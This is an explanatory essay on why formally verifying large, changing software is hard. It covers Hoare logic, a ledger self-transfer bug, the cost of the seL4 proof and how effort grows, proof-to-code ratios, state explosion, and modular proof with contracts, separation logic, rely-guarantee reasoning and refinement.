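# Formal verification of large, changing software systems and why it is hard to scale

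## What a formal proof about a program establishes

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to establish that a program meets a precise statement of what it should do. Most programmers instead rely on testing, which means running the code on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Galois' *formal methods*, an introduction by a company that verifies software, makes the comparison with Pythagoras's theorem. Measuring triangles cannot establish the theorem, because there are always more triangles. Similarly, a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

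A verification has four parts. The implementation is the program itself. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must do, and it must be far more precise than ordinary speech. Wayne points out in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* that "the list is sorted" is too vague because it doesn't say what the list contains or what order counts as sorted. A usable specification would say that for any two positions i and j in a list of integers, if i < j then the number at i is no larger than the number at j. The proof is a chain of logical steps from the text of the program to the specification. The checker is a program that examines every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Early proofs about programs had no checker and relied on the author's care, and by Wayne's account much of the code that people had "proved" this way would crash as soon as anyone ran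 it.

Most specifications of code are conditions attached to its functions. A precondition must hold before a function runs, and a postcondition is what the function then guarantees. Tony Hoare published the logic that connects them in 1969. In today's usual notation, {P} S {Q} means that if P holds before the statement S runs, and S finishes, then Q holds afterwards. Hoare's rules turn claims about programs into claims about arithmetic. For example, if x must be greater than 5 after the assignment x := x + 1, substituting x + 1 for x in the postcondition gives x + 1 > 5, so x must be greater than 4 before the assignment. A verifier can work backwards through a whole function this way, one statement at a time, and then has only to show that the precondition implies the formula it reaches at the top.

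A formal proof establishes that a program is correct relative to its specification, but not that the specification captures what the people who asked for the software want. Galois gives the example of a reactor monitor that should shut the plant down when the temperature leaves its safe range. The monitor's function accepts any reading below 2,200, and its contract requires it to return true below 2,200 and false otherwise. A tool can prove that the function meets this contract for every possible integer. But the function also accepts a reading of minus 5,000 degrees from a broken sensor, and the proof still succeeds because neither the code nor the contract sets a lower bound.

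### A ledger that creates money

An invariant is a property that every step of a program must preserve. Take a ledger of accounts with one operation, which moves an amount x from account a to account b:

```
transfer(a, b, x):
    from_balance = balance[a]
    to_balance   = balance[b]
    balance[a]   = from_balance - x
    balance[b]   = to_balance + x
```

The precondition is that x is not negative and that a holds at least x. The invariant is that the sum of all balances is the same before and after each complete transfer, although it is briefly short by x between the transfer's two writes. If the sum is right at the start and every transfer preserves it, then by induction it is right after any number of transfers in any order, so a short proof can cover a ledger that runs for years.

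A programmer would probably test this with two customers. If Alice has 100, Bob has 50, and Alice sends 30, the balances become 70 and 80. Sending nothing or the whole 100 also works. The function has no branches, so any one of these tests executes every line, and a coverage tool would report 100%.

If Alice sends 30 to herself, the code reads her balance twice and gets 100 both times. It subtracts 30 from the first copy and writes 70. Then it adds 30 to the second copy and writes 130 over the 70. Alice now has 30 more than she started with, and she can repeat the transfer to gain more.

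An attempted proof runs into this case even if nobody has thought of it. Call the opening balances A and B, and the sum of all the other accounts R. If a and b are different accounts, the proof takes one line: the total was A + B + R, it is now (A − x) + (B + x) + R, and these are equal. A proof checker will not accept that line without the condition that a and b differ. To work out what balance[a] holds after the write to balance[b], it uses the rule for tables, under which a write to one entry is guaranteed to leave another unchanged only if they are different entries. The proof must therefore also cover the case where a and b are the same account. In that case, the total before was A + R and the total after is A + x + R, so the proof must show that x = 0. The precondition does not imply this, so the proof cannot be completed, and the values a = b, A = 100 and x = 30 give a concrete example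 of the bug.

There are two natural fixes. One is to add the precondition that a and b differ, which every caller of transfer must then ensure. The other is to read b's balance only after writing a's. When Alice transfers 30 to herself, her balance then drops from 100 to 70, the program reads 70, and it writes back 100. With this change, both cases of the proof succeed.

In September 2020 an attacker used this bug against iToken, a token of the lending platform bZx, and gained control of about $8 million in cryptocurrency. Milo (2020), in *Preventing an $8M attack on Ethereum's bZx deFI platform with property-based testing*, traces the bug to a single misplaced line, which two security firms had missed in 19 person-weeks of auditing. 昏鸦 (2020), in *DeFi 项目 bZx-iToken 盗币事件分析*, a Chinese analysis of the theft, attributes it to a missing check that the two addresses differ. Both describe the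 same few lines of code and, in effect, the two repairs above. CodeHawks' *Self-Transfer Token Duplication* (2025), a finding from a beginners' auditing contest, describes the same mistake in another token, where any holder could mint coins by paying themselves.

Property-based testing would also have found the iToken bug, as Milo, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) show in *Finding smart contract vulnerabilities with ConCert's property-based testing framework*. In this kind of testing, a person states a general property, such as the constant total, and a program generates random inputs in search of a violation. Much of the benefit therefore came from writing the invariant down. A proof has to cover self-transfers, whereas random testing can miss them if the generator is unsuitable. A generator that picks both parties from a pool of ten accounts will try a self-transfer about one time in ten,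 while one that picks each party independently from all possible addresses will almost never try one.

### What the person supplies and what the machine does

Tools for formal verification fall into three broad families, and they divide the work between person and machine quite differently.

In model checking, a person supplies a model of the system, usually a finite one, and a property. The machine then searches the possible states for one in which the property fails, so nobody has to write a proof. For the ledger, a model with two accounts, balances from 0 to 3 and amounts from 0 to 3 has only 256 combinations of balances, parties and amount. Half of them are self-transfers, so the search would find the bug at once. But each added component multiplies the number of states. Ten accounts with 64-bit balances already have 2^640 possible states, and although good tools avoid visiting states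 one by one, people generally keep their models small. The model is also often of a design and not the code. The consultancy Thoughtworks notes that engineers at Amazon Web Services used the specification language TLA+ to check how the DynamoDB database replicates data and survives faults. Such a check covers the design, and programmers can still make mistakes when they implement it.

With a solver-based verifier, a person writes the code and annotates it with preconditions, postconditions and invariants. The tool works through the code roughly as Hoare's rules prescribe and produces a set of formulas. It passes these to an automatic solver, which searches for values that would make one of them false. If no such values exist, the formula holds. A tutorial from Aptos Labs gives an example of a failed proof using the Move Prover, a verifier for a blockchain programming language. A function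 adds 1 to a counter held in a single byte, and its specification has to list every condition under which it may abort. Verification fails, and the prover returns a counterexample in which the counter is at 255, the largest value a byte can hold. Aptos' *Move Prover User Guide* fixes this with a one-line clause stating that the function aborts when the counter equals 255. The proof then succeeds with no further help. On harder code, the solver may run out of time and return neither a proof nor a counterexample. The person then has to supply intermediate facts, called lemmas, that break the problem into pieces the solver can manage.

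A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, leaves most of the argument to its user. A person (or nowadays an AI system) states a theorem about the program and writes the proof, with some automation for routine stretches, and a small program checks each step. This method can be used to prove nearly any kind of property that mathematics can express, including properties far beyond an automatic solver. Researchers used it to verify the operating-system kernel seL4. However, the user must justify steps that a mathematician would leave unstated. Wayne's example is the rule that a + (b + c) equals (a + b) + c. Someone has to prove it or take it from a library, and it is unsafe to use for fixed-size integers in C++. Adding −1 to the largest integer and then adding 1 is harmless, but adding the 1 first overflows, and the language leaves the result undefined. The ledger proof above also assumed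 unlimited numbers. On a real machine it needs a further precondition, that b's new balance fits in the space reserved for it.

### What undecidability rules out

A formal proof can establish a property of a particular program even though no algorithm can decide that property for every program. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their text looks, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. These results rule out a tool that gives a correct yes or no answer for every program without help. A tool that may answer "unknown" on some programs can still be right whenever it gives a definite answer. A person may find a proof that the tool could not, and a finished proof can be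 checked mechanically. Programmers can also rewrite code that is hard to verify. *Proving Program Termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2011) describes a method for Turing's own problem that builds a termination argument piece by piece and can cope with large programs. So if most software remains unverified, the reasons are cost and missing specifications more than Rice's theorem.

### Three senses of scale

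When people ask whether verification "scales", they may mean whether it can handle more code, keep up with more frequent changes, or cover more of a program's behaviour. Progress on one of these need not bring progress on the others.

Linux is a useful yardstick for the amount of code in a large system. Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits* puts the kernel's source tree at 31.4 million lines of code on 1 November 2026, or 41.6 million with comments and blank lines. Such figures depend on the counting tool. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, sk measured one earlier version with four counters and got totals between 40.4 and 43.2 million. The figures also somewhat overstate how much would need to be proved, since much of Linux consists of hardware drivers, and parts of those are generated tables of register definitions. Even so, Linux is about three thousand times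 the size of the best-known verified programs, which run to roughly ten thousand lines. Its AMD graphics driver alone, at 6.35 million lines, is about six hundred times their size.

A proof is also about one version of a program. Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* counts 20,260 commits, or recorded changes, in the full development cycle of Linux 7.3. A cycle lasts nine or ten weeks, so this is around 300 changes a day. For 7.4, developers submitted 19,671 commits in the merge window alone, the period of about two weeks at the start of a cycle when the project takes in new code. The typical number had been 13,000 to 14,000. Phoronix attributes much of the increase to AI tools. *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, is more cautious. He says AI may not be the only cause, and that another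 possible factor is that people expect 7.4 to be the next version with long-term support. At 300 changes a day, Linux would change some nine thousand times during a month spent writing a proof, though many of those changes would not touch the code the proof was about.

How much of a program's behaviour a proof covers is easier to overlook, because people use the word "verified" whether it covers a little or a lot. Wayne contrasts a proof that a login system never crashes or accepts a wrong password with a proof that it also locks the account after three wrong attempts. The ledger has the same gap, since a transfer function that does nothing keeps the total constant, and so does one that moves the money from b to a. To exclude them, the specification must require that a's balance falls by x, that b's rises by x, that every other account stays as it was, and that a transfer from an account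 to itself changes nothing. A proof of all this would establish functional correctness, the property that a program does everything its full specification requires on every allowed input. The Rust compiler checks a much narrower property, memory safety, in ordinary Rust code each time a programmer builds it, even in large codebases that change constantly. It would accept either faulty transfer function.

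## Why proof effort grows faster than the code

Much of the evidence on proof effort comes from one system, the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is an operating-system kernel reduced to the code that must run with full control of the hardware. Device drivers and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. seL4's developers finished proving its functional correctness in July 2009 and published detailed figures on the work, but people often quote those figures without saying what they include.

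### What the seL4 proof cost

*seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, the team's own account, puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers about 7,500, and 600 lines of assembly. The team first wrote a working prototype in Haskell, a high-level programming language, and imported it into Isabelle as a detailed design. One proof shows that the design does what the abstract specification requires, and another shows that the C code follows the design.

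The usual figure for the length of the seL4 proof is 200,000 lines of Isabelle, which includes frameworks, libraries and proofs that tools generated. Gernot Heiser, who led Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives 165,000 lines for the hand-written part in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025). The group's *Proof Statistics* page describes all 200,000 lines as manually written, but the team's own account lists generated proofs among them.

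The figures for effort run from 11 to 25 person-years. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break the work down, and most of the disagreement disappears once the parts are laid side by side:

| Person-years | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | Designing, prototyping and writing the kernel |
| 11 | The two proofs about seL4 |
| 20.5 | The two proofs, half a person-year on specifications, and 9 person-years on tools and reusable libraries |
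| 22.7 | The 20.5 person-years of verification plus the kernel itself |
| 25 | The whole project, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped |

The last row comes from Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, which puts the kernel proof itself at about 12 person-years. The figure of 20 person-years sometimes quoted for the proof therefore includes work on tools that a later project could reuse. The 2014 paper estimates that applying the same methods to a new kernel would take 8 person-years, including 6 for the proof. These figures are rough, as the team kept a careful weekly count of effort only for some of its later proofs.

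Proving the design against the abstract specification took 8 of the 11 person-years of work specific to seL4, and about 80% of that time went into invariants. Invariants therefore took about 6.4 person-years, more than half of the total.

### Every operation against every invariant

Invariants take a lot of work to prove because each proof has to cover the whole program. The seL4 team give the example of the scheduler's queues, which are linked lists of threads. One invariant might state that every back link in a list points to the right neighbour and that every active thread is in some queue. The proof must show that every function preserves this invariant, including functions that don't add or remove threads, because any function that writes through a pointer could damage the list.

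The team proved about 80 such invariants about the detailed design, and the kernel's speed depends on some of them. For example, before seL4 reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to that block. Searching the whole system would be slow. The invariants guarantee that every live object is tied to an entry in a central record, so the kernel can compare one pointer instead. The code for this check is very short, but justifying it involves nearly every part of the kernel.

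Suppose the ledger from the previous section has three operations, deposit, withdraw and transfer, and two invariants, that the balances add up to the cash the bank holds and that no balance is negative. Each operation must preserve each invariant, which makes six small proofs. If the bank then lets shops place holds on customers' money, the ledger needs two more operations, to place a hold and to release it, and a third invariant, that the amount on hold in an account never exceeds its balance. Five operations and three invariants make fifteen proofs. Six of the nine new proofs concern the new operations, but the other three concern deposit, withdraw and transfer, whose code has not changed.

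Two of those three proofs fail. If Alice has 100, with 80 on hold, and sends Bob 50, the call satisfies transfer's precondition but leaves her with a balance of 50 and a hold of 80. Withdraw has the same fault. The programmers must change both functions and then prove the two older invariants again for the new code.

If every feature adds one operation and one invariant, N features need N² proofs. Ten features need 100 proofs and twenty need 400. The twentieth feature alone adds 39. This count overstates the human work, since many of the proofs are trivial. An operation that never accesses the scheduler's queues obviously preserves their invariants, and a tool can often prove this without human help. The number of hard proofs depends on how much data the operations share, and in a microkernel they share a lot.

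seL4's history includes one case with numbers, and there the growth was milder than N². After proving a first version, the team added interrupts, page tables and address spaces. The existing invariants needed only minor adjustments, but the new features brought many invariants of their own, which the team had to prove over the whole kernel. The change modified about 12% of the existing prototype and added another 37%. Verifying it took 1.5 to 2 person-years, or about 32% of the time the team had spent on verification up to then. If effort grew strictly with the square of code size, a program 37% larger would have needed almost 90% more. By then the team had its tools and knew the code, which may explain part of the difference, but one case cannot separate these effects.

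### Measuring the growth

*Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) uses a larger dataset to compare the size of each lemma's statement with the size of its proof. It covers 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from six projects. Four were parts of the seL4 verification, and the other two were the largest software verifications in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of work in Isabelle.

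Matichuk's doctoral thesis, *Automation for Proof Engineering* (2018), explains the measures. The size of a statement is the number of distinct concepts needed to write it, including those its concepts' definitions use directly or indirectly. The size of a proof is its number of lines, including those of every lemma it relies on from the same project. Lines from older libraries are not counted.

In the ledger, the lemma that a transfer leaves the total unchanged mentions transfer, total and equality. The definition of transfer uses table lookup, table update, addition and subtraction, and the definition of total uses lookup again and summation. The lemma's size is therefore 8, not counting the precondition. If transfer later consults a schedule of fees that takes 50 definitions to describe, the size rises to 58, although the wording of the lemma may stay the same. The measure reflects how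 much of the program a statement depends on, which the length of the statement would not show.

In each of the six projects, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size, so a statement twice as large needed about four times as much proof. When statement size included every definition the statement mentioned, R² (1 for a perfect fit, 0 for none) ranged from 0.154, a very weak relationship, to 0.845. Matichuk traces the worst fit to lemmas that mention large definitions their proofs never use. For example, "the kernel's specification holds or it does not" can be proved in one line because the same is true of any statement, but this way of counting makes it as large as the entire specification. When Matichuk and his colleagues discounted unused definitions, R² rose to between 0.73 and 0.937.

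Those better numbers are less useful for planning than they seem. Nobody can compute the corrected size exactly, and approximating it requires knowing which definitions the finished proof used. Klein, Andronick and colleagues reply in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that an experienced engineer could use judgement to remove the obviously irrelevant definitions before starting. But they also report that the curve's coefficients differed widely between projects, so a team starting a new project would not know how steep its curve would be. The 15,018 lemmas are also far from independent, because both measures are cumulative and large lemmas in the same project share many definitions and proof lines.

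A later study of the whole Archive, summarised by Klein and colleagues, found that the quadratic relationship fitted well (R² above 0.7) in only about 50 of some 200 articles. Software verifications were the most strongly represented among the best fits, which suggests that the relationship is connected to checking properties against programs and is not a general feature of formal proof. Matichuk's explanation, which the ledger illustrates, is that a team proving n properties of a program with k lines has to consider each property at each line. The work therefore grows as n × k, and larger programs usually have more properties worth proving.

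Klein and colleagues found that lines of proof rose in proportion to person-weeks, with an R² of 0.914, and that the length of the specification for each seL4 system call rose in proportion to the C code behind it. Combined with the quadratic relationship between specification size and proof length, these results suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification, and hence roughly with the square of the code. They regard this as tentative. The study of proofs counted the definitions behind each lemma, whereas the study of code counted lines of specification, and nobody has shown that the two measures rise together.

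No such rule can hold for every program. A few lines of code could check that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Verifying that code for numbers of any size would require proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Conversely, a program with 100,000 lines of tangled code could be easy to verify if it returns before running any of them. Matichuk argues that most software worth verifying is like neither of these, because programmers have to be able to convince themselves that it works. Most of the work is therefore in applying fairly ordinary arguments to a large amount of code.

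### The dispute over proof-to-code ratios

Papers on verified systems often report lines of proof per line of code and treat a lower ratio as a sign of a better method. Heiser calls the comparison meaningless because a team can lower its ratio by proving less, and he uses sorting as an example. If the specification requires only that the output be a list in ascending order, as long as the input, then a function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on meets it. If the specification also requires every number in the output to come from the input, a function given 1, 0, 1 could still return 0, 0, 1. To exclude this, the specification must also require each number to appear as often in the output as in the input. A correct sorting function satisfies all three versions with the same code, but each version needs a longer proof than the one before.

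Heiser also gives the length of each system's specification, which the ratios don't include. CertiKOS is another verified kernel, SeKVM is a version of the Linux component that runs virtual machines, and Ironclad is a set of secure applications and the system software they run on. The sizes are in thousands of lines.

| System | Method | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification |
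|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Proof assistant | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | Proof assistant | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | Proof assistant | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | Solver-based verifier | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

seL4 has the most lines of proof per line of code of the four systems, which makes it look the least efficient, but it also has by far the longest specification. If proof length grows with the square of specification length, it is fairer to compare the systems by dividing proof length by the square of specification length, with both measured in thousands of lines. The result is about 7 for seL4, 8 for SeKVM, 48 for CertiKOS and 3 for Ironclad. seL4 and SeKVM are close on this measure, although their ratios of proof to code differ by a factor of three.

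Heiser has an interest in this result because the usual ratio makes his own group's system look worst. He had used the ratio himself in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), as a hopeful sign for Cogent, a programming language his group designed to reduce verification effort. But the sorting argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and it shows that ratios mean little unless the specifications are equally complete.

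His replacement is less well supported than his objection. Matichuk and colleagues measured lemmas within Isabelle projects and counted size in defined concepts, but Heiser applies the curve to whole systems in several languages and counts lines. He notes that he has very few data points and that his curves are not predictions. One of the two anonymous systems in his full table shows how fragile the comparison is. It has only 500 lines of code and uses a solver-based verifier, but still needed 10 lines of proof per line of code, twice Ironclad's figure. Heiser suspects that fixed overheads dominate at that size.

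With the same caution, he reads the table as showing that a solver-based verifier needs about a fifth as much proof as a proof assistant for a specification of the same length. Even if he is right, the saving is a constant factor. If proof length grows with the square of specification length, the same amount of proof would cover a specification only a little over twice as long.

### When the machine does the searching

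In model checking, most of the effort is computing time, which can grow much faster than the square. Suppose two threads run at once, each taking 10 steps, and the processor may switch between them after any step. Each possible order of steps is determined by which 10 of the 20 time slots go to the first thread, so there are 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 orders. With three threads of 10 steps, there are 30!/(10! × 10! × 10!), or about 5.55 trillion. A machine that tried a million orders a second would take about a fifth of a second for two threads and about 64 days for three.

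Most checkers avoid some of this by recording the states they have visited, because many orders lead to the same state. If the threads shared no data and did not branch, a state would be just the position of each thread, from 0 to 10. That makes 11² = 121 states for two threads and 11³ = 1,331 for three. Shared data adds more states, because the contents of memory can depend on which thread wrote last. Each additional thread still multiplies the total, a problem known as state explosion. In the university lecture *Verification and seL4*, Heiser (2021) lists it among the main weaknesses of model checking.

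Using symmetry reduces the number of states to check without weakening the result. If ten accounts in a ledger follow identical rules, checking the state in which Alice has 70 and Bob has 80 also covers the state in which Alice has 80 and Bob has 70. Ten accounts can be rearranged in 10! ways, so symmetry can reduce the number of states by a factor of up to 3.6 million. But the ten accounts with 64-bit balances from the previous section have 2^640 states, and dividing by 3.6 million still leaves about 2^618. The method also requires the parts to be interchangeable, which accounts are not if one has an overdraft, and threads are not if one has a higher priority.

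Abstraction merges states that differ only in details thought not to matter. If a model records only whether each balance is zero or positive, ten accounts have just 1,024 combinations. The model must allow for everything that any of the merged states could do. When Alice has money and sends some of it, the model has to allow both a positive balance and a zero balance afterward, because it does not record amounts. If no allowed outcome violates a property, the property holds for the real program too. But the checker may raise a false alarm about an outcome that is impossible in the real program, such as Alice having nothing left after sending 30 out of 100. Without amounts, the model also cannot express the most important invariant here, that the total stays the same.

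Bounded search keeps the details but looks only at executions up to a chosen length. Any failure it finds is real, but it gives no assurance about longer executions. With the original transfer function, it would find Alice's payment to herself at the first step. Aptos' tutorial has a one-byte counter that overflows when it passes 255, and a search that starts at zero and stops after 200 additions would miss the overflow. More generally, as Heiser says in his lecture, a tool that cannot examine every state either raises false alarms because it includes behaviour the program doesn't have, or misses errors because it leaves out behaviour the program does have.

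A proof assistant avoids this particular explosion because a single argument can cover infinitely many states. The proof that the ledger's total stays constant is as short for a million accounts as for two. Concurrency still adds a lot of proof work, because an invariant that holds before and after an operation may fail briefly during it, when another thread could see the inconsistent state. For this reason, the seL4 team limited their 2009 proof to a single processor and designed the kernel to run with interrupts switched off, checking for waiting interrupts only at a few chosen points. These restrictions removed most of the orderings the team would otherwise have had to consider, so seL4's small size only partly explains why the proof was feasible.

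### The price of a line

Published costs for seL4 range from $127 to $700 per line of code, and the higher figures include more of the project. The 2014 paper gives $362 per line for all 22.7 person-years of work, and $127 for the 8 person-years that a similar kernel would take. Both imply about $139,000 per person-year. Klein, writing soon after the team finished the proof, gives $700 per line for all 25 person-years and less than $350 for the 12 spent on the kernel. His figures imply about $244,000 per person-year, so most of the gap between $362 and $700 comes from different assumptions about the cost of labour.

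People have also changed the meaning of the $362 figure when repeating it. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a white paper from General Dynamics and the seL4 group, assigns it to the correctness proof alone, though it includes the cost of developing the kernel. Heiser's 2016 article puts the cost at under $400 per line, excluding one-off spending on tools and libraries, but the $362 includes 9 person-years of work on those. Without that work, the kernel and its proof would cost about $218 per line.

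How this compares with ordinary development depends on the choice of baseline:

- In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein and colleagues put verification at about five times the cost of good conventional engineering. This fits the full cost of seL4, since SLOCCount, a program that estimates cost from code size, puts an unverified kernel of that size at 4 person-years.
- Heiser's 2016 figure is two to three times. He compares seL4 with Pistachio, an earlier and unverified microkernel that took about 6 person-years, and he leaves out the tools.
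- The 2014 paper arrives at a factor of two by setting the 8 person-years it estimates for a repeat against SLOCCount's 4. No team had carried out that repeat when the paper appeared.

Verification looks cheaper when compared with certified high-assurance software. The Common Criteria are an international scheme for certifying product security, with seven levels. The team quotes an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for level six, which would come to $8.7 million for seL4. (The team's original 2009 paper printed $10,000, which the 2014 paper corrects as a typing error.) seL4 also has a formal link between its design and its code, which even level seven does not require. Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair. Certification mostly concerns security rather than functional correctness, and its cost covers more than checking the design. The $1,000 figure is also weak,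 because Heiser attributes a similar number, from about 2006, to Green Hills, a company that sells a competing kernel.

The proof that the C code follows the abstract specification is reusable. Once the team had it, they could prove many other properties using only the much simpler specification. Proving integrity, meaning that no program can change data without permission, took 7.4 person-months this way. The 2014 paper estimates that the same proof would have taken about ten times as long on the source code. Confidentiality took 40.7 person-months because the team first had to rewrite the specification to remove choices it had left open, and then repair the existing proofs. Together, the security proofs added $78 per line to the cost.

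These figures date from between 2009 and 2016 and measure the effort of human specialists writing proofs. They are a poor guide to larger programs, because effort per line stays the same only if total effort grows in proportion to code. A million lines is about 115 times the size of seL4. If the 11 person-years of seL4-specific proof grew in proportion, verifying a million lines would take about 1,300 person-years. If they grew with the square of code size, it would take about 145,000. Neither number is a forecast, because nobody has data anywhere near that size, but how fast effort grows clearly matters far more than the effort per line at seL4's size. Klein considered functional correctness for millions of lines infeasible when he wrote. He also thought seL4 an unfavourable case, because almost everything in a microkernel is connected to everything else, and he expected programs with cleaner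 internal boundaries to scale better.

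## Proving a system from its parts

Programmers cope with size by dividing a program into modules, and dividing the proof the same way ought to reduce the work. Heiser calculates the saving in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*. Suppose the effort V of verifying a system grows with the square of S, the size of its specification. If programmers split the system into k independent modules, each with a specification of size S/k, then each module takes V/k² to verify, and all k take k × V/k² = V/k. Ten equal modules would take a tenth as much effort as the undivided system.

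Heiser calls this vastly oversimplified. Real modules differ in size, and their specifications usually add up to more than the specification of the whole, because they must also describe internal boundaries that users never see. Someone must then prove that the modules together satisfy the overall specification. The extra specification alone can cancel the benefit of dividing the system. If it makes each module's specification c times longer, the total effort becomes c²V/k, which is no less than V once c reaches √k, or a little over three for ten modules. Dividing a system therefore helps most when the boundaries are few and simple to describe.

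### Contracts between functions

The usual boundary is a function's contract, which consists of its precondition, its postcondition and a frame clause listing what the function may change. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, illustrate contracts with a function that reverses an array by swapping entries from the outside in:

```
swap(a, i, j):   exchange a[i] and a[j]
reverse(a, n):   for each i from 0 while i < n/2:
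                     swap(a, i, n-1-i)
```

The contract of swap requires both positions to lie inside the array. It guarantees that the two entries change places and, in its frame clause, that nothing else changes. A verifier first proves this from the code of swap. When it then verifies reverse, it checks at each call that i and n−1−i lie inside the array, then assumes swap's guarantee without looking at swap's code. The proof of reverse also needs a loop invariant that after i rounds, the i entries at each end have changed places and the middle is untouched. The second half of that invariant depends on swap's frame clause. Without such a clause, as *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) explains, the verifier must assume that the function may have changed any location it could reach.

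Lin and colleagues then damage the contracts in three ways without changing the code. If reverse guarantees nothing, a verifier cannot prove that a main program reversing [1, 2, 3] gets [3, 2, 1], so reverse needs a stronger postcondition. If swap requires i ≥ j, the proof of reverse fails on a three-entry array, where i is 0 and j is 2, so swap must drop the requirement. If reverse requires only that n is not negative, without requiring the array to have n entries, it cannot meet swap's precondition. It then needs a stronger precondition, which every caller must establish. Callers that cannot do so must strengthen their own preconditions, and so on up the chain of calls.

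The program was correct in all three cases. A proof can fail because the code has a bug or, as *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) points out, because a contract lacks an assumption or a guarantee. In a large program, the faulty contract may be many calls away from the function whose proof fails.

### The frame rule

Frame clauses become awkward when a program uses pointers, because two names may refer to the same piece of memory. The ledger's self-transfer bug had this cause. Separation logic extends Hoare's logic to handle this problem. Reynolds describes the logic in *Separation Logic* as joint work with Peter O'Hearn and others.

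Separation logic adds an operator, ∗, which people read as "and separately". MPI-SWS's *Basics of separation logic* defines P ∗ F as true if memory splits into two disjoint parts, with P true of one and F true of the other. The formula x ↦ 0 means that the memory cell at address x holds 0, so x ↦ 0 ∗ y ↦ 0 means that two different cells both hold 0. With an ordinary "and", x and y could be the same address.

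The frame rule lets a proof about a small part of memory apply to a larger one:

> From {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ F} C {Q ∗ F}, provided that C does not modify any variable mentioned in F.

*Software Specification*, a set of university lecture slides, gives an example with two memory cells. A command writes 2 to the cell at x, which turns x ↦ 0 into x ↦ 2. The frame rule adds y ↦ 0 to both the precondition and the postcondition, so the cell at y still holds 0. This works because {P} C {Q} holds in separation logic only if every cell C accesses is either described by P or newly allocated by C. O’Hearn (2019) calls the memory that a component accesses its footprint.

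The side condition is about program variables, which are not memory cells. Suppose F is the assertion that the cell at y holds the same number as the variable x, and both are 3. The command x := 5 doesn't change the cell, but it makes F false, so the rule must not allow the conclusion that F still holds afterward.

For the ledger, let a and b be the addresses of two balances. The contract of transfer becomes

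> {a ↦ A ∗ b ↦ B} transfer(a, b, x) {a ↦ A − x ∗ b ↦ B + x}

The ∗ in the precondition excludes self-transfers, because one cell cannot lie in both parts of memory. The contract mentions only two accounts, so in a ledger with a million accounts, the other 999,998 balances form F, and a single use of the rule shows that none of them changes. O’Hearn, Yang and Reynolds (2009) explain that if the specification of each procedure had to describe the internal data of every module the procedure might reach, a change inside one module would alter the specifications of all the procedures that use it.

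The rule helps least when modules have to share memory. For example, a fraud monitor might have the invariant that a warning flag is on exactly when Alice's balance is below 10. The invariant depends on the same cell that transfer writes to, so the two can't be separated by dividing memory. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg developed a logic whose frame rule allows a command to read the data that F depends on, but this doesn't help with transfer, which writes to that data. The programmers must either make transfer update the flag or show that the monitor always runs before anyone relies on the flag.

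### Threads that share data

With several threads, another thread may change the data between any two steps of a proof. Rely-guarantee reasoning, which Cliff Jones introduced in the early 1980s, gives each thread two extra conditions. The rely describes every change that other threads may make between this thread's steps. The guarantee describes every change that the thread makes itself. A proof then has to show three things:

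1. Each thread meets its own postcondition, using only facts that remain true under any change its rely allows.
2. Every step of each thread satisfies that thread's guarantee.
3. Each thread's guarantee implies the rely of every other thread.

Suppose a thread withdraws 30 from Alice's account. It checks that the balance is at least 30, then subtracts 30 in one uninterruptible step. Its rely condition is that no other thread lowers the balance, so the balance stays at least 30 between the two steps, however many deposits occur. A deposit thread can guarantee that it never lowers the balance, so the two proofs can be combined without listing the possible orders of the threads' steps.

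If a second thread also makes withdrawals, it cannot guarantee that it never lowers the balance, so the third check fails. This failure corresponds to a real bug. With 50 in the account, both threads can check the balance before either subtracts, leaving Alice's balance at −10. One repair is a lock that a thread must hold from its check through its subtraction. Each thread then guarantees to change the balance only while it holds the lock.

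When guarantees are conditions on individual steps, each thread's proof can soundly assume that the other threads meet theirs, even though this looks circular. If any guarantee were ever violated, there would be a first violation. Every other thread would have met its guarantee up to that point, and the violating thread's proof shows that it cannot violate its own guarantee under those conditions.

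### Refinement in layers

A system can also hide its data representation behind a layer. The layer offers operations on an abstract state, and its code uses only the operations of the layer below. The top layer of the ledger might treat balances as a table T that maps accounts to amounts, while the layer below stores them in an array and finds each account's position with a function, slot.

To connect the layers, the programmers state that T(a) = array[slot(a)] must always hold for every account a. They then prove that each operation preserves this relation. Setting T(a) to v in the table corresponds to writing v to array[slot(a)], which preserves the relation for a. For any other account b, T(b) has not changed, so array[slot(b)] must not change either. This requires a and b to have different slots, which the storage layer must maintain as an invariant. Proofs about transfer can then use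 T and ignore the array. If the programmers later replace the array with a tree, they must redo the proof that connects the layers, but not the proofs above it.

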